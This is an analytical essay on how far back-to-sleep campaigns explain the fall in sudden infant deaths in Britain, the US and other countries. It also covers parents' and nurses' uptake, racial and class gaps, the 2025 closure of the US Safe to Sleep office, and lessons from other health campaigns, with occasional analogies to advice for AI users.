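Deaths in Britain were already falling when the campaign began late in 1991. They had peaked in 1988, and the rate fell from about 2 per 1,000 births in 1989 to 1.7 in 1990. The Lullaby Trust's research summary probably understates the campaign's effect. It gives a rate of 0.68 after the Avon study appeared and 0.5 in the decade after the launch, which would mean that most of the fall came before the campaign. But the 531 deaths in 1992 amount to nearly 0.8 per 1,000 births, so the rate is very unlikely to have reached 0.68 before the launch.

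Müller-Nordhorn and colleagues date the turning points much earlier. They fitted smooth curves to the rates of sudden infant death in 29 countries. The curves peaked in 1980 in the United States and New Zealand, in 1982 in the Netherlands, in 1984 in Australia and in 1985 in England and Wales. These dates are all years before any campaign, so if they are exact, rates were already falling when the campaigns began. But when rates stay level and then drop suddenly, a smooth curve fitted to them starts to fall before the drop. This seems to have happened with England and Wales, where the number of SIDS deaths was highest three years after the curve's peak.

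The US SIDS rate peaked before American doctors had given any official advice against front sleeping. The smoothed rate fell from 1.59 per 1,000 in 1981 to 1.30 in 1990, or about 2 percent a year, so something was already slowly reducing these deaths before the advice. From 1990 to 1995 the rate fell by nearly 8 percent a year, more than three times as fast.

NICHD announced that about 1,600 fewer babies had died of SIDS in 1995 than in 1992, and that the drop in SIDS deaths accounted for about a third of that year's fall in all infant deaths. Donna Shalala, the US health secretary, said there was "every reason to believe" that Back to Sleep had made the difference. But the American Academy of Pediatrics had issued its recommendation two years before Back to Sleep began, so the campaign itself can't account for the whole decrease since 1992.

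A general difficulty with the precedent is that there is stronger evidence that sleeping position mattered than that official campaigns did. In several countries, the news first reached parents through studies, lectures and newspapers, so it is hard to separate what governments added by paying for leaflets and television time from what parents would have learned anyway.

### Countries that campaigned early and late

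Comparing countries that gave the advice at different times is one way to separate its effect from that of other changes in the same period. The table uses ISPID's rates for 1990 and 1995. Its last column subtracts SIDS from all postneonatal deaths, which is approximate because some countries' SIDS counts include a few deaths in the first month of life.

| Country | National campaign | SIDS, 1990–95 | Other postneonatal deaths, 1990–95 |
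|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1990 | −72% | −34% |
| England and Wales | 1991 | −64% | −13% |
| Australia | 1991 | −59% | −18% |
| New Zealand | 1991 | −28% | +10% |
| Ireland | 1992 | −71% | −36% |
| Sweden | 1992 | −60% | −37% |
| Canada | 1993 | −19% | −8% |
| United States | 1994 | −33% | −13% |
| Belgium | 1995–96 | −27% | +19% |

SIDS fell by 59 to 72 percent in the countries that had campaigned by 1992, apart from New Zealand, and by 19 to 33 percent in Canada, the United States and Belgium, which campaigned later. France is perhaps the most telling case. The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW) put the French rate above 1.5 per 1,000 in 1992, when the British rate had already halved. France launched its campaign in 1994, and by 1995 its rate was 0.76. Explaining these falls by better hospitals or less smoking would require a reason why the improvement reached Britain two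 or three years before France.

New Zealand and Belgium fit the pattern less well. New Zealand was among the first to campaign, but its SIDS rate fell by only 28 percent in these years, possibly because many parents responded to the first advice by placing babies on their sides rather than their backs. Belgium's rate fell before it had a national campaign, although Belgian parents had almost certainly heard the news from the Netherlands. Part of Belgium's fall may also reflect a change in diagnosis, since other postneonatal deaths rose by half as much as SIDS deaths fell.

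### Does the change in habits explain the American fall?

If front sleeping causes SIDS and parents stop placing babies on their fronts, the odds ratios from case-control studies should predict roughly how far deaths will fall. The United States is a good place to test this because researchers surveyed parents every year. The share of babies placed on their fronts fell from about 70 percent in 1992 to 24 percent in 1996.

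Call the risk to a baby who does not sleep on its front 1. With the odds ratio of 2.95 that Gilbert and colleagues obtained from studies done before the advice changed, a front sleeper's risk is 2.95, and the average risk for all babies in 1992 is

0.70 × 2.95 + 0.30 × 1 = 2.37

In 1996 it is

0.24 × 2.95 + 0.76 × 1 = 1.47

The second figure is 38 percent below the first, which matches the actual fall in the SIDS rate over the same four years. With the odds ratio of 6.91 from studies done after the advice changed, the same calculation gives a fall of 53 percent.

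The exact match is partly luck. The confidence interval around 2.95 runs from 1.69 to 5.15, which corresponds to predicted falls of 21 to 49 percent. Any result in that range would have passed, so the test is useful but not very demanding. Front sleeping declined by 66 percent, so that change could not have reduced SIDS by more than 66 percent, even if SIDS had killed only front sleepers. The later and larger falls must have had other causes as well.

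Several errors in the calculation may also cancel out. It assumes that every baby moved off its front then slept on its back, but the 1992 advice also allowed the side position, and The Lullaby Trust's summary cites a 36 percent increase in risk for side sleeping. If all the babies not on their fronts had slept on their sides, the predicted fall would be about 30 percent. The families who changed first were probably at lower risk to begin with, which would make the true effect smaller still. However, the earlier slow decline of about 2 percent a year would have produced a fall of 8 or 9 percent in four years without any advice. Removing that leaves a fall of about 32 percent to attribute to sleeping position, and an odds ratio of about 2.4 would be enough to produce it.

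NICHD was cautious about inferring cause and effect when it announced the survey results. Two trends that move together in one country over four years could share a cause or match by chance. Still, the calculation could have produced evidence against the theory, and it did not. If front sleeping had fallen by two-thirds and deaths had barely changed, the case-control studies would have looked badly wrong.

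Researchers in Tasmania could better test the effect because they had recorded more about each baby in their cohort than its sleeping position. *Sudden infant death syndrome*, an editorial in the British Medical Journal, reports that they examined more than 30 factors that might have contributed to the decline in SIDS there and attributed 70 percent of it to less front sleeping. This is probably the best single estimate of how much of an early fall the change in position explains, though it comes from one small island and leaves 30 percent to other factors.

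New Zealand offers a check on the later period, when few babies there still slept on their fronts and the remaining change was from side to back. SIDS deaths fell by 63 percent between 1993 and 2004. *The continuing decline in SIDS mortality* cites a postal survey showing that the share of babies sleeping on their backs rose from 24.4 percent in 1992 to 72.3 percent in 2005. It estimates that this change could account for a 39 to 48 percent fall in deaths, or between three-fifths and three-quarters of the actual fall. The estimate assumes that the back position itself protected the babies, so any healthy adopter effect in the underlying studies would affect it too.

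### What else was saving babies

Richard Goldstein and colleagues made the best-known argument that the campaigns get too much credit. They analyzed 947,156 US infant deaths from 1983 to 2012, as HealthDay (2015) reports. SIDS deaths fell by 71 percent, but deaths from other causes also fell, by 38 to 43 percent. The researchers used deaths from other causes as a proxy for how vulnerable babies were in general, and estimated what would have happened to SIDS if it had followed the same trend. The two moved together for most of the thirty years but diverged clearly from 1994 to 1996, when Back to Sleep began. Goldstein attributes much of the rest of the SIDS decline to less smoking, fewer teenage pregnancies and better care for premature babies, who are at higher risk of SIDS.

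If general improvements would have cut SIDS by 38 to 43 percent without any advice, they would have left it at around 60 percent of its original level. It fell to 29 percent, so something else must have halved it again. But part of that second halving happened because deaths that would once have been recorded as SIDS were given other diagnoses. SUID, which this change doesn't affect, fell by 40 percent between 1990 and 2015, no more than deaths from other causes fell in Goldstein's slightly longer period. Someone who compared only the start and the end could conclude that sleeping position had made no difference.

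The years in between make that conclusion hard to believe. Nearly all of the fall in SUID happened before 1999. Contemporary Pediatrics (2025) reports that total US infant mortality fell by another 24.2 percent from 1999 to 2022, while the SUID rate rose slightly. If better care and healthier mothers drove the fall in sudden deaths in the 1990s, it is odd that their effect stopped just as the change in sleeping position slowed. A defender of Goldstein's view could reply that more bed sharing hid the continuing benefit, and the death records can't rule that out.

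The decline in smoking more plausibly added to the effect of changing babies' sleeping position than accounted for the fall in deaths by itself. Smoking was a strong risk factor in the New Zealand study, and its decline must have prevented some deaths. But smoking declines too gradually to explain why deaths in England and Wales fell by two-thirds in four years. New Zealand's campaign addressed smoking as well as sleeping position, so its effect can't be attributed to any one piece of advice.

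Müller-Nordhorn and colleagues raise vaccination as another possibility. Fewer parents vaccinated their babies against whooping cough after reports of neurological complications, and vaccination in Britain, West Germany and the United States recovered only in the late 1980s and early 1990s. That timing fits fairly well. Vaccinated babies also have a lower risk of SIDS in case-control and cohort studies, but the healthy adopter effect is a concern here too.

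### Finland's low rate without a campaign

Finland never ran a national back-sleeping campaign. *Prevalence and Temporal Trends of Deformational Plagiocephaly and Brachycephaly in Finland* (Vuola, Heliövaara and colleagues, 2026) explains that the country already had few SIDS deaths, about 0.41 per 1,000 births from 1969 to 1980. The smoothed Finnish rate peaked at 0.57 in 1986, compared with 2.09 in Norway and 1.00 in Sweden. Clinics commonly recommended the side position until the early 2000s, although the official guideline had favored the back since 2000.

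Finnish data on flattened heads in babies give an indirect sign of when sleeping habits changed there. Doctors diagnosed the condition in 9.8 of every 100,000 babies born from 1987 to 1999 and in 60.6 of every 100,000 born from 2000 to 2010. Doctors had also become more aware of the condition, and the older coding system had no specific code for it, so the actual increase was less than sixfold. Still, the rise suggests that back sleeping became common in Finland about a decade later than in Britain.

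Finland had a low SIDS rate for years before most of its babies slept on their backs. Sleeping position could still matter, because if Finnish parents seldom put babies on their fronts, a campaign against it could have prevented few deaths. The Netherlands also had a very low rate before its doctors began recommending front sleeping in the 1970s. But Finland's low rate is hard to explain if back sleeping accounts for the whole difference between countries. Denmark's experience is also hard to explain that way. Its SIDS rate peaked at 1.83 in 1986 and then fell sharply, as in other high-rate countries, yet only 33 percent of its babies slept on their backs in the late 1990s. Moving babies off their fronts may account for most of the fall in deaths, and moving them from their sides to their backs for somewhat less.

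### The long plateau and the latest figures

The US SUID rate was 93.9 per 100,000 births in 1999. In 2024 it was 93.6, according to CDC's *Trends in SUID Rates by Cause of Death, 1990–2024* (2024), updated in August 2026. The rate was almost the same after 25 years of further advice, including the campaign that was renamed and widened in 2012.

CDC's *Characteristics of Sudden Unexpected Infant Deaths* shows the rate rising about 9 percent, from 92.9 in 2020 to 100.9 in 2022. A study led by Elizabeth Wolf, a pediatrician at Virginia Commonwealth University, found a rise of about 12 percent, from 89.9 to 100.5. Contemporary Pediatrics quotes Wolf as saying that an earlier study had found an increase among Black infants, and that the newer data showed one among infants overall. The two series have nearly the same figure for 2022 and differ mainly in their starting point. Most of the rise seems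 to have reversed by 2024, when the rate was well below that of 2022 and barely above that of 2020, although CDC describes it as increasing since 2020. All of these deaths occurred before the government closed the office behind the campaign in April 2025.

SIDS deaths leveled off partly because fewer babies were still sleeping on their fronts. If 70 percent of babies sleep that way and the odds ratio for SIDS is 2.95, ending the practice would prevent 58 percent of SIDS deaths. If 24 percent do, ending it would prevent 32 percent of a smaller total. A successful campaign therefore achieves most of what it can in its first few years, and the deaths that remain have more to do with other risks.

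National figures also average over large differences between states. Erck Lambert and colleagues found that state SUID rates in 2013 to 2015 ranged from 33.2 to 202.2 per 100,000 births. Compared with 2000 to 2002, the rate had fallen by 41 percent in Colorado and 38 percent in Wisconsin, but in Alaska it had risen from 147.1 to 202.2. The largest fall, 44.5 percent, was in Washington, D.C. The researchers suggest that programs for Black families there may have helped, but some of the fall probably came from a change in the city's population. Black mothers, whose babies die of SUID at nearly twice the rate of other groups, accounted for 66.6 percent of births in the city in 2000 and 50.1 percent in 2015.

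Britain's rate kept falling for longer. *Unexplained deaths in infancy, England and Wales* (Office for National Statistics, 2025) counts SIDS together with deaths whose cause remained unascertained after investigation. The combined rate fell from 0.50 per 1,000 births in 2005 to 0.32 in 2012, and has changed little since. In 2023 it was 0.28, from 164 deaths. That rate is provisional, and late registrations may raise it, as they raised the 2022 rate from 0.28 to 0.31. *SIDS and SUDC Facts and Figures* (The Lullaby Trust, 2025) reports that deaths across the United Kingdom fell from 278 in 2013, or 0.41 per 1,000, to 188 in 2023, or 0.29 per 1,000.

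British coroners now divide unexplained infant deaths almost equally between SIDS (0.14 per 1,000 live births) and "unascertained" (0.13). The SIDS rate alone is 92 percent below the 1990 figure of 1.7, but the combined rate is about 84 percent below it.

Ireland had one of the largest falls in SIDS, but its rate may now be rising again. Casey (2026), in *Significant increase in rates of 'cot death' in Ireland*, reports that the country's register of child deaths has called for a renewed focus on prevention. Ireland has fewer than 100 SIDS deaths a year, so its rate can vary a lot by chance.

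In England and Wales, the plateau varies with parents' occupation. Among babies with at least one parent in a managerial or professional job, the rate of unexplained deaths has fallen steadily since 2004, to 0.08 per 1,000 in 2023. Among other families, it has leveled off or risen since about 2015. For babies whose parents have routine or manual jobs, the rate in 2023 was 0.38 per 1,000, more than four times as high.

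## How parents' habits changed and where they did not

The evidence that American parents stopped putting babies to sleep on their fronts comes mainly from a telephone survey, the National Infant Sleep Position Study. Each year from 1992, researchers called about 1,000 people who looked after a baby at night and asked how they usually put the baby down. In each of the first five years, 97 percent named a usual position, so the campaign had to get parents to replace an existing habit.

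### Who changed, and how fast

*Factors associated with the transition to nonprone sleep positions of infants* (1998) reports that front sleeping fell from 70 to 24 percent between 1992 and 1996, while side sleeping rose from 15 to 39 percent and back sleeping from 13 to 35 percent. The side was therefore the most common position in 1996, two years into the Back to Sleep campaign. *Trends and factors associated with infant sleeping position* (Colson, Rybin and colleagues, 2009) found that back sleeping kept rising until 2001 and then leveled off. NICHD's announcement of those results, *Study Links Factors to Choice of Infant Sleep Position*, puts the plateau at roughly 70 percent.

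Parents who already had a child were slower to change. In the first five years, their odds of putting a baby to sleep on its front were 1.68 times those of first-time parents. Many had presumably done the same with the older child and seen no harm. Most AI users are more like these experienced parents than new ones, since a campaign would reach them after they had formed habits that had mostly worked well.

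Later surveys suggest some further progress. Bombard, Kortsmit and colleagues (2018), in *Vital Signs*, report that 21.6 percent of mothers in 32 states and New York City usually put their babies to sleep on the side or front in 2015. In the 15 states with longer records, the share fell from 27.2 percent in 2009 to 19.4 percent in 2015. Ding, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Nonsupine Sleep Position Among US Infants*, found a share of 12.0 percent among babies up to four months old from 2016 to 2022, with no overall trend. The two surveys used the same wording but different samples of families, so the lower figure may not mean that habits had improved since 2015.

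Both surveys recorded what parents usually did, so they don't show how often parents made exceptions. The Hospitalist describes a study of 3,297 mothers in which 77 percent usually put their babies on their backs, but only 49 percent always did. The 28 percent who usually but not always did so matter because the front position is especially dangerous for a baby unused to it.

Some parents also stop putting their baby to sleep on its back as it grows. *Infant Care Practices, Caregiver Awareness of Safe Sleep Advice* (Cole, Young and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 137 studies of what parents know and do. In one American study, front sleeping rose from 12 percent at one month to 20 percent at three months, within the period of highest risk. A New Zealand study found no front sleepers at six weeks and 3.3 percent at four months. Parents in some other places followed the advice much more closely,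 and in one Japanese group 96.7 percent used only the back position.

### The people who passed the advice on

In the national survey, the share of caregivers who had heard from at least one source that the back was the best sleeping position rose from 38 percent in 1994 to 79 percent in 1998. Doctors had the strongest influence. Caregivers whose doctor recommended the back and not the front had 3.37 times the odds of using the back position. Because back sleeping was common, the odds ratio overstates how much more likely these caregivers were to use it. If 30 percent of parents would have used the position anyway, the share with 3.37 times the odds would be about 59 percent. Caregivers who heard the same advice from a doctor, a nursery nurse, something they read, and radio or television had six times the odds.

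Nurses could also show parents what to do. *Position for newborn sleep* (2001) reports on the parents of 100 babies who came to a city clinic for their two-week checkup. The parents most likely to use the back position at home said both that a doctor or nurse had told them to and that they had seen hospital staff place their baby only on the back. The sample was small, and parents who had adopted the position may have been more likely to remember the advice and the example.

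Hospital staff had to change their own habits first. In 1992, when researchers interviewed the head nurse of every newborn nursery in Missouri, 58 percent disagreed with the Academy's new recommendation, and 32 percent of the nurseries still put babies on their fronts. By 1999 all of the nurseries put babies on their backs or sides. But in a survey of 528 nurses, almost three-quarters put babies on their sides at least some of the time, although 96 percent knew the guideline was to put them on their backs. Forty-five percent thought a baby kept only on its back might choke.

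In New Zealand, nurses from Plunket, an independent child health foundation, already visited 90 percent of infants, according to Centre for Public Impact's *New Zealand’s National Cot Death Prevention Programme* (2016). They explained the advice and put stickers about it on the record book that every new parent received, so parents saw it again whenever they opened the book.

There is less evidence for the effect of television on its own. In Britain, Anne Diamond's broadcasts coincided with the letter to doctors and the leaflets for parents, so nobody can separate their effects. Her lobbying for government money may have mattered as much as the broadcasts, since The Lullaby Trust could not have paid for a campaign on that scale.

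### "Side or back" becomes "back only"

Allowing the side position was reasonable advice in 1992, and it moved many babies off their stomachs. The Academy had publicly dropped it by 2005, after researchers learned that babies placed on their sides often roll over. But many parents did not hear about the change from their doctors. Between 2003 and 2007, according to NICHD, only 53.6 percent of caregivers said a doctor had told them to place babies exclusively on their backs. "We can't equivocate, or the message gets lost," said Eve Colson, who led the study. Marian Willinger, who oversaw NICHD's SIDS research, thought some health professionals did not know the advice had changed.

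*Effectiveness of the ‘Back-to-Sleep’ campaigns among healthcare professionals*, by de Luca and Hinde, reviewed 21 studies containing 25 surveys of doctors, nurses and midwives from 1992 to 2009. Nineteen of the surveys were American. Between 2000 and 2010, the share of professionals who knew that babies were at lowest risk when sleeping on their backs rose from about 50 percent to almost 80 percent. By 2004 nearly all of them told parents not to put babies to sleep on their fronts. Pediatricians were better informed than their colleagues, and in the one study that compared the advice they gave, 74 percent of pediatricians and 62 percent of other professionals recommended the back. Pediatricians' better knowledge would have been little help to most British parents, who see midwives and health visitors and may never meet a pediatrician.

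De Luca and Hinde report a puzzling fall in the share of professionals who knew that any sleeping position other than the front lowers the risk, from about 97 percent in the 1990s to about 90 percent at the end of the 2000s. They suggest that the campaigns promoted sleeping on the back without saying enough about the dangers of sleeping on the front. But a nurse who had learned that the side was also unsafe might well have denied that "any" other position would do, and her answer would then be marked wrong even though she knew more. The latest surveys also came from Italy and Turkey, where official campaigns had been late or perhaps absent, so the decline may partly reflect a change in who answered.

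In the study of 3,297 mothers interviewed from 2011 to 2014, 14 percent still usually put their babies on their sides. At least six years after the 2005 correction, these mothers had either not heard it or not been persuaded by it. AI products can change within months, so advice on using them would probably need correcting more often than advice on infant sleep did, and people could keep habits they learned from the first version of the advice after the product it was meant for no longer exists.

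### A trial of messages to mothers

Surveys can show that parents who heard the advice were more likely to follow it, but these parents may also have been the most attentive to advice in general. Rachel Moon, a pediatrician at the University of Virginia who helped write the Academy's guidelines, and her colleagues avoided this problem by running a randomized trial. They recruited 1,600 mothers of healthy newborns at 16 American hospitals in 2015 and 2016.

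The trial tested nurse training and phone messages together. MDedge's *Mobile messages support safe sleep practices* describes four groups. Each mother gave birth in a hospital where nurses had received extra training in either safe sleep or breastfeeding, and then received messages about either safe sleep or breastfeeding. Because every mother got a similar amount of attention, a difference between groups would point to the content of the messages or training. The messages contained short videos and asked about the mother's own practices. They arrived daily for 11 days and then every three or four days until day 60, about 25 in all (iMedicalApps, 2017).

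In total, 1,263 mothers completed the final survey. The table compares those who received safe sleep messages with those who received breastfeeding messages, regardless of their nurses' training.

| What mothers reported | Safe sleep messages | Breastfeeding messages | Adjusted difference, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baby sleeps on its back | 89.1% | 80.2% | 8.9 (5.3 to 11.7) |
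| Shares the parents' room but not their bed | 82.8% | 70.4% | 12.4 (9.3 to 15.1) |
| No soft bedding | 79.4% | 67.6% | 11.8 (8.1 to 15.2) |
| Uses a pacifier | 68.5% | 59.8% | 8.7 (3.9 to 13.1) |

The messages nearly halved the share of babies who did not sleep on their backs, from 19.8 to 10.9 percent. The researchers had to message about 11 mothers to gain one more back sleeper, which costs little if the messages are automatic. The extra nurse training had no significant effect of its own. This is consistent with the earlier evidence that nurses matter, because most hospitals had been teaching safe sleep for years by 2015, and the trial measured only what another round of training added.

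There are reasons to be cautious about the result. Mothers reported their own behavior, and those who had just received two months of videos knew the approved answers. Their babies were on average 11 weeks old at the final survey, so most of the mothers had received their last message only a few weeks before, and the habit may have weakened later. The trial was also cluster-randomized, with whole groups of mothers assigned by chance, so it contained fewer independent comparisons than if 1,600 mothers had been assigned individually.

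The trial was too small to show whether the messages saved lives. At the current US rate, only one or two of 1,600 babies would die suddenly and unexpectedly, whichever messages their mothers watched. If sleeping in a position other than on the back doubled the risk of such a death, the change in position that the mothers reported would prevent about 7 deaths per 100,000 births. Detecting that reliably would take a trial of about six million families. Researchers testing advice to AI users would face the same difficulty with any rare harm, and would probably have to measure habits instead, as this trial did.

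### Families the campaigns reached less well

Black American parents also moved away from putting their babies to sleep on their fronts, but more slowly. The table shows the share of babies who usually slept on their backs. The figures come from different surveys, so the gap within each row is more reliable than the change from one row to the next.

| Period | White | Black | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
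| 1994 | 27% | 17% | 10 |
| 1998 | 58% | 31% | 27 |
| About 2007 | 75% | 58% | 17 |
| 2015 | 84% | 62% | 22 |
| 2016–22, babies up to four months | 90% | 73% | 17 |

The first two rows come from the national telephone survey, as do the figures for about 2007, which Contemporary Pediatrics reports. The last two rows come from Bombard et al. and Ding et al. The gap nearly tripled in the campaign's first four years, and the later surveys do not show it closing. In the newest data, back sleeping was also less common in poor households and households with a smoker, so babies already at higher risk were less likely to benefit from the advice.

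Lack of information explains only part of this. From 1995 to 1998, 86 percent of caregivers who put babies on their fronts said that everyone who had advised them had recommended another position. Of those who went against this advice, 82 percent gave the baby's comfort as a reason. Colson and colleagues found that worries about comfort and choking, together with doctors' advice, almost entirely explained which position caregivers chose between 2003 and 2007. Race no longer predicted the choice once they accounted for these factors.

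It is encouraging that a campaign can answer a worry about choking. But Colson's later study of 3,297 mothers still found differences by race and education. MDedge reports that the mothers' attitudes, what they believed other people expected of them, and how much control they felt over the baby's position seemed to matter at least as much. A leaflet for parents is unlikely to change what a grandmother thinks, and NICHD seems to have recognized this, since it also produced pamphlets for grandparents.

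In New Zealand, the SIDS rate among Māori babies was 6.9 per 1,000 births in 1991, compared with 2.5 for the whole country. According to an account quoted by the Centre for Public Impact, monitoring showed that the program's original messages had not lowered the rate in the country's minority population. Officials then produced messages aimed at Māori families and began developing a separate program for Māori mothers. They could respond because they counted deaths by group, while a national average would have shown only that SIDS had halved within two years.

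### From one instruction to a list

American doctors now also tell parents to use a firm, flat surface, keep soft bedding out of the crib, and share a room with the baby but not a bed. Parents follow some of this advice much less than the advice to put babies to sleep on their backs. In 2015, 78 percent of mothers usually did so, but 38.5 percent used soft bedding, most often bumper pads or thick blankets, and 61.4 percent shared a bed with the baby at least occasionally. If the three habits were unrelated, fewer than one mother in five would have followed all three recommendations. New Zealand promoted five protective practices, and in a survey of 172 mothers there, 43 percent followed all five.

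The newer items on the list are also harder for parents to follow, which makes it difficult to tell whether a longer list dilutes the message. A separate sleeping place requires money and space, which turning a baby over does not, and a nursing mother may lose sleep if she keeps the baby out of the parents' bed. In the opinion piece *Safe Sleep Programs Work*, Bourque (2025), an emergency pediatrician, writes that families often want to follow the advice but have low incomes or several caregivers in different homes. Her department delivered portable cribs and sleep sacks along with the teaching, and a month later families reported less bed sharing and less soft bedding. She describes no comparison group, so it is hard to know how much the supplies contributed.

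Moon's trial is also evidence against the idea that parents failed to adopt some habits because the campaign recommended too many. The messages improved four practices by similar amounts, perhaps because mothers received them over two months. A campaign that teaches AI users several habits might work better if it introduced each one when it became relevant instead of printing them all on one leaflet.

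Bed sharing is the most disputed item on the list. In *Trends and factors associated with infant bed sharing, 1993-2010*, Colson, Willinger and colleagues (2013) treat its strong association with SIDS and other sleep-related deaths as established. Critics of a blanket warning accept that some bed sharing is very dangerous, above all with a parent who smokes or has been drinking, but doubt that the same warning should go to a sober, nonsmoking mother who is breastfeeding. To avoid the bed, she may nurse the baby on a sofa and fall asleep there, which is more dangerous. Doctors also tell her to breastfeed, and that advice is in tension with the warning against bed sharing. In the 2015 survey, 63.8 percent of mothers who were breastfeeding at eight weeks shared a bed with the baby, compared with 56.9 percent of those who were not.

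Defenders of the simple rule can reply that higher-risk families may not realize that exceptions for low-risk families exclude them. Cole and colleagues cite a pooled odds ratio of 6.27 for infants who share a bed with a mother who smokes, and a Norwegian study in which 51.4 percent of smoking mothers routinely shared a bed with their infants. The critics probably describe the risk to an individual family more accurately. But doctors must give advice that exhausted parents can apply at night, and the survey figures suggest that neither the strict rule nor a qualified one would be easy to follow.

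### When a side effect is easier to see than the benefit

Back sleeping makes a flattened head more likely, and parents can see a flat spot but not a death that the position may have prevented. In an Australian study included in Cole's review, most parents stopped following the safe sleep guidelines once they noticed or began to worry about a flat spot. Many bought special pillows, often when the baby was about a month old, although pillows bring another danger. The parents said a misshapen head worried them more than sudden death because it was more of a reality.

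The campaign's answer to flat spots is "tummy time", in which the baby lies on its front while awake and supervised. NICHD features this on the home page of the Safe to Sleep website. It lets parents do something about flat spots while still putting the baby to sleep on its back. An AI campaign would need similar answers for users who find a precaution annoying, because they will notice the annoyance every day but may never notice the harm that the precaution prevents.

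### Keeping the advice going

MPR News reports that researchers think the rise in sleep-related deaths from 2020 to 2022 may be related to parents missing safe sleep information when access to health care was limited during the pandemic.

The surveys neither confirm nor rule this out. Among babies up to four months old, the share who usually slept on the side or front rose from 7.1 percent in 2020 to 13.1 percent in 2022, but it had been even higher in 2018, and the margins of error are wide. The clearest increase was among Hispanic babies. But CIDRAP's *Sudden infant deaths have increased among Black babies, new data show* describes a study that found the rise in deaths since 2020 among Black babies, while rates for White babies were fairly stable. The survey included only 22 Black babies of that age in 2022, so it could easily have missed a change in how Black families put their babies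 to sleep.

In April 2025, the government closed the NICHD office that ran Safe to Sleep. Moon, who had worked with the office, learned from a contact's email that the campaign had ended with it. A month later, Belkoura (2025) reported that the Trump administration had cancelled federal participation, while the National Institutes of Health maintained that it had made no final decision. Parents could still download the pamphlets that May, but the website listed many of them as temporarily unavailable to order. In October 2026, the site invited visitors to order free materials, but this does not show that anyone is writing new pamphlets or contacting hospitals, which was a large part of the office's work.

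First Candle, a charity that has taken part in the campaign since it began, intends to continue teaching parents. Its representative, Alison Jacobson, often hears bereaved parents say, "Nobody told me." She said the charity could not afford to replace the free materials that hospitals and state health departments used to request.

Nobody has yet measured whether closing the federal office changed what parents do. Doctors and nurses can still give the advice without it, and most parents who put their babies to sleep on their backs may never have seen its pamphlets. In June 2025 Bourque warned that staff cuts at CDC also threatened the agency's registry of sudden infant deaths. The registry was still operating in September 2026, when Riehle-Colarusso and colleagues published its data through 2024, which do not yet include deaths after the office closed.

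## How other public safety campaigns have fared

Most public campaigns change behavior far less than the infant sleep campaigns did. In the early 2000s, Leslie Snyder and colleagues pooled evaluations of 48 US health media campaigns on subjects such as smoking, seat belts and cancer screening. The average correlation between exposure to a campaign and doing what it recommended was about 0.09, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If about half of all people follow the advice, that amounts to a difference of 9 percentage points, such as 54.5 percent of people in towns with the campaign and 45.5 percent in towns without it. For a habit that only a tenth of people have, the difference is about 5 points.

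The share of American babies put to sleep on their stomachs fell by 46 points between 1992 and 1996. On the same scale, that is a correlation of about 0.46, five times that of the average campaign. This comparison overstates the campaign's effect because the 46 points include the effect of everything parents heard from doctors and the news, some of it before the campaign began. Even so, anyone who models an AI campaign on Back to Sleep is using an unusually successful example.

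### What reviews of campaigns find

*Use of mass media campaigns to change health behaviour* (Wakefield, Loken and Hornik, 2010) assessed the evidence on 18 subjects. It found strong evidence of benefit for tobacco, and for seat belts and drunk driving when police enforcement accompanied the advertising. It found moderate evidence for diet, exercise, condom use and vaccination, and little evidence that campaigns reduce drinking or suicide. It lists infant sleep among the successes.

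Most of these campaigns ran alongside other measures, such as a new tax, a school program or easier access to a clinic, so it is hard to say how much the advertising contributed. Gains from tobacco, diet and exercise campaigns tended to fade once the advertising stopped.

Some campaigns may do harm. Between 1998 and 2004, the US Congress spent nearly $1 billion on a campaign to keep young people off marijuana. A national evaluation found no benefit, and it found some evidence that young people who saw more of the campaign became more inclined to try the drug. Wakefield and colleagues suggest that the advertisements made marijuana use look common and therefore normal. An AI campaign could likewise make confiding in chatbots look normal by dwelling on how many people do it.

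Later research has found similar results. Snyder's preliminary analysis of 37 fruit and vegetable campaigns, cited in *The effects of policy actions to improve population dietary patterns*, found an average correlation of 0.08. NIHR, Britain's public funder of health research, describes the evidence on tobacco campaigns as mixed (*Mixed evidence shows some impact of mass media campaigns promoting tobacco control*). *Effectiveness of vaping prevention campaign messages on cognitive and behaviorally proximal outcomes* pooled six studies with 3,641 participants and found the messages raised young people's estimate of the risks by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Raising people's estimate of a risk may not change what they do. Similarly, many American nurses knew the guideline on back sleeping but still put babies on their sides.

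### What "truth" did to teenage smoking

The "truth" anti-smoking campaign, which began in 2000, is one of the best-evaluated attempts to change an addictive habit through advertising. The American Legacy Foundation ran it with money from a settlement between tobacco companies and US states. Its advertisements focused more on how cigarette companies had misled the public than on the health risks of smoking.

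Matthew Farrelly and colleagues estimated the effect of the truth antismoking campaign by comparing television markets that carried many of its advertisements with markets that carried fewer. Smoking among American school students fell from 25.3 percent in 1999 to 18.0 percent in 2002, and it fell faster where the campaign was heavier. The researchers attributed about 22 percent of the decline to the campaign, or 1.6 of the 7.3 percentage points. In a later study that followed individuals, they estimated that the campaign had kept about 450,000 young people from starting to smoke by 2004. These figures are less secure than those from a randomized trial would be, because the markets may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for.

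An effect of 1.6 points is far smaller than the change in infant sleep, but in a population of millions it still means many people. A campaign's sponsor also seems to affect its results. Young people who saw more of the tobacco company Philip Morris's advertisements telling them not to smoke reported stronger intentions to smoke. Alcohol companies' campaigns for safe drinking did not change how people drank. These results are a reason to be wary of AI companies sponsoring safety advice, whether in a campaign about habits or in the "truth" campaign on AI that some people have proposed.

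### Aspirin and the near disappearance of Reye's syndrome

Warnings against giving aspirin to children with flu or chickenpox are probably the closest parallel to the infant sleep campaigns. They were meant to prevent Reye's syndrome, a rare illness that affects the brain and liver and usually follows a viral infection. *Reye's Syndrome in the United States from 1981 through 1997* (Belay, Bresee and colleagues, 1999) reports that 31 percent of patients with known outcomes died.

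As with front sleeping, the evidence came from case-control studies. Three published between 1980 and 1982 linked Reye's syndrome to aspirin taken during the infection that preceded it. CDC began cautioning doctors and parents in 1980, and the surgeon general issued an advisory in June 1982. *Effects of Professional and Media Warnings About the Association Between Aspirin Use* (Soumerai, Ross-Degnan and Kahn, 1992) describes how the aspirin industry resisted by financing a pediatricians' group, whose lobbying and threats of lawsuits helped keep half a million government pamphlets in a warehouse in 1983. Warning labels became compulsory only in 1986.

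Most of the decline had happened by then. Doctors reported 555 cases in 1980, an average of just under 100 a year in 1985 and 1986, no more than 36 a year from 1987, and no more than two a year from 1994 to 1997. Measuring from 1980 exaggerates the fall somewhat, because annual cases in the preceding years had ranged from about 250 to 550, depending partly on which viruses were circulating.

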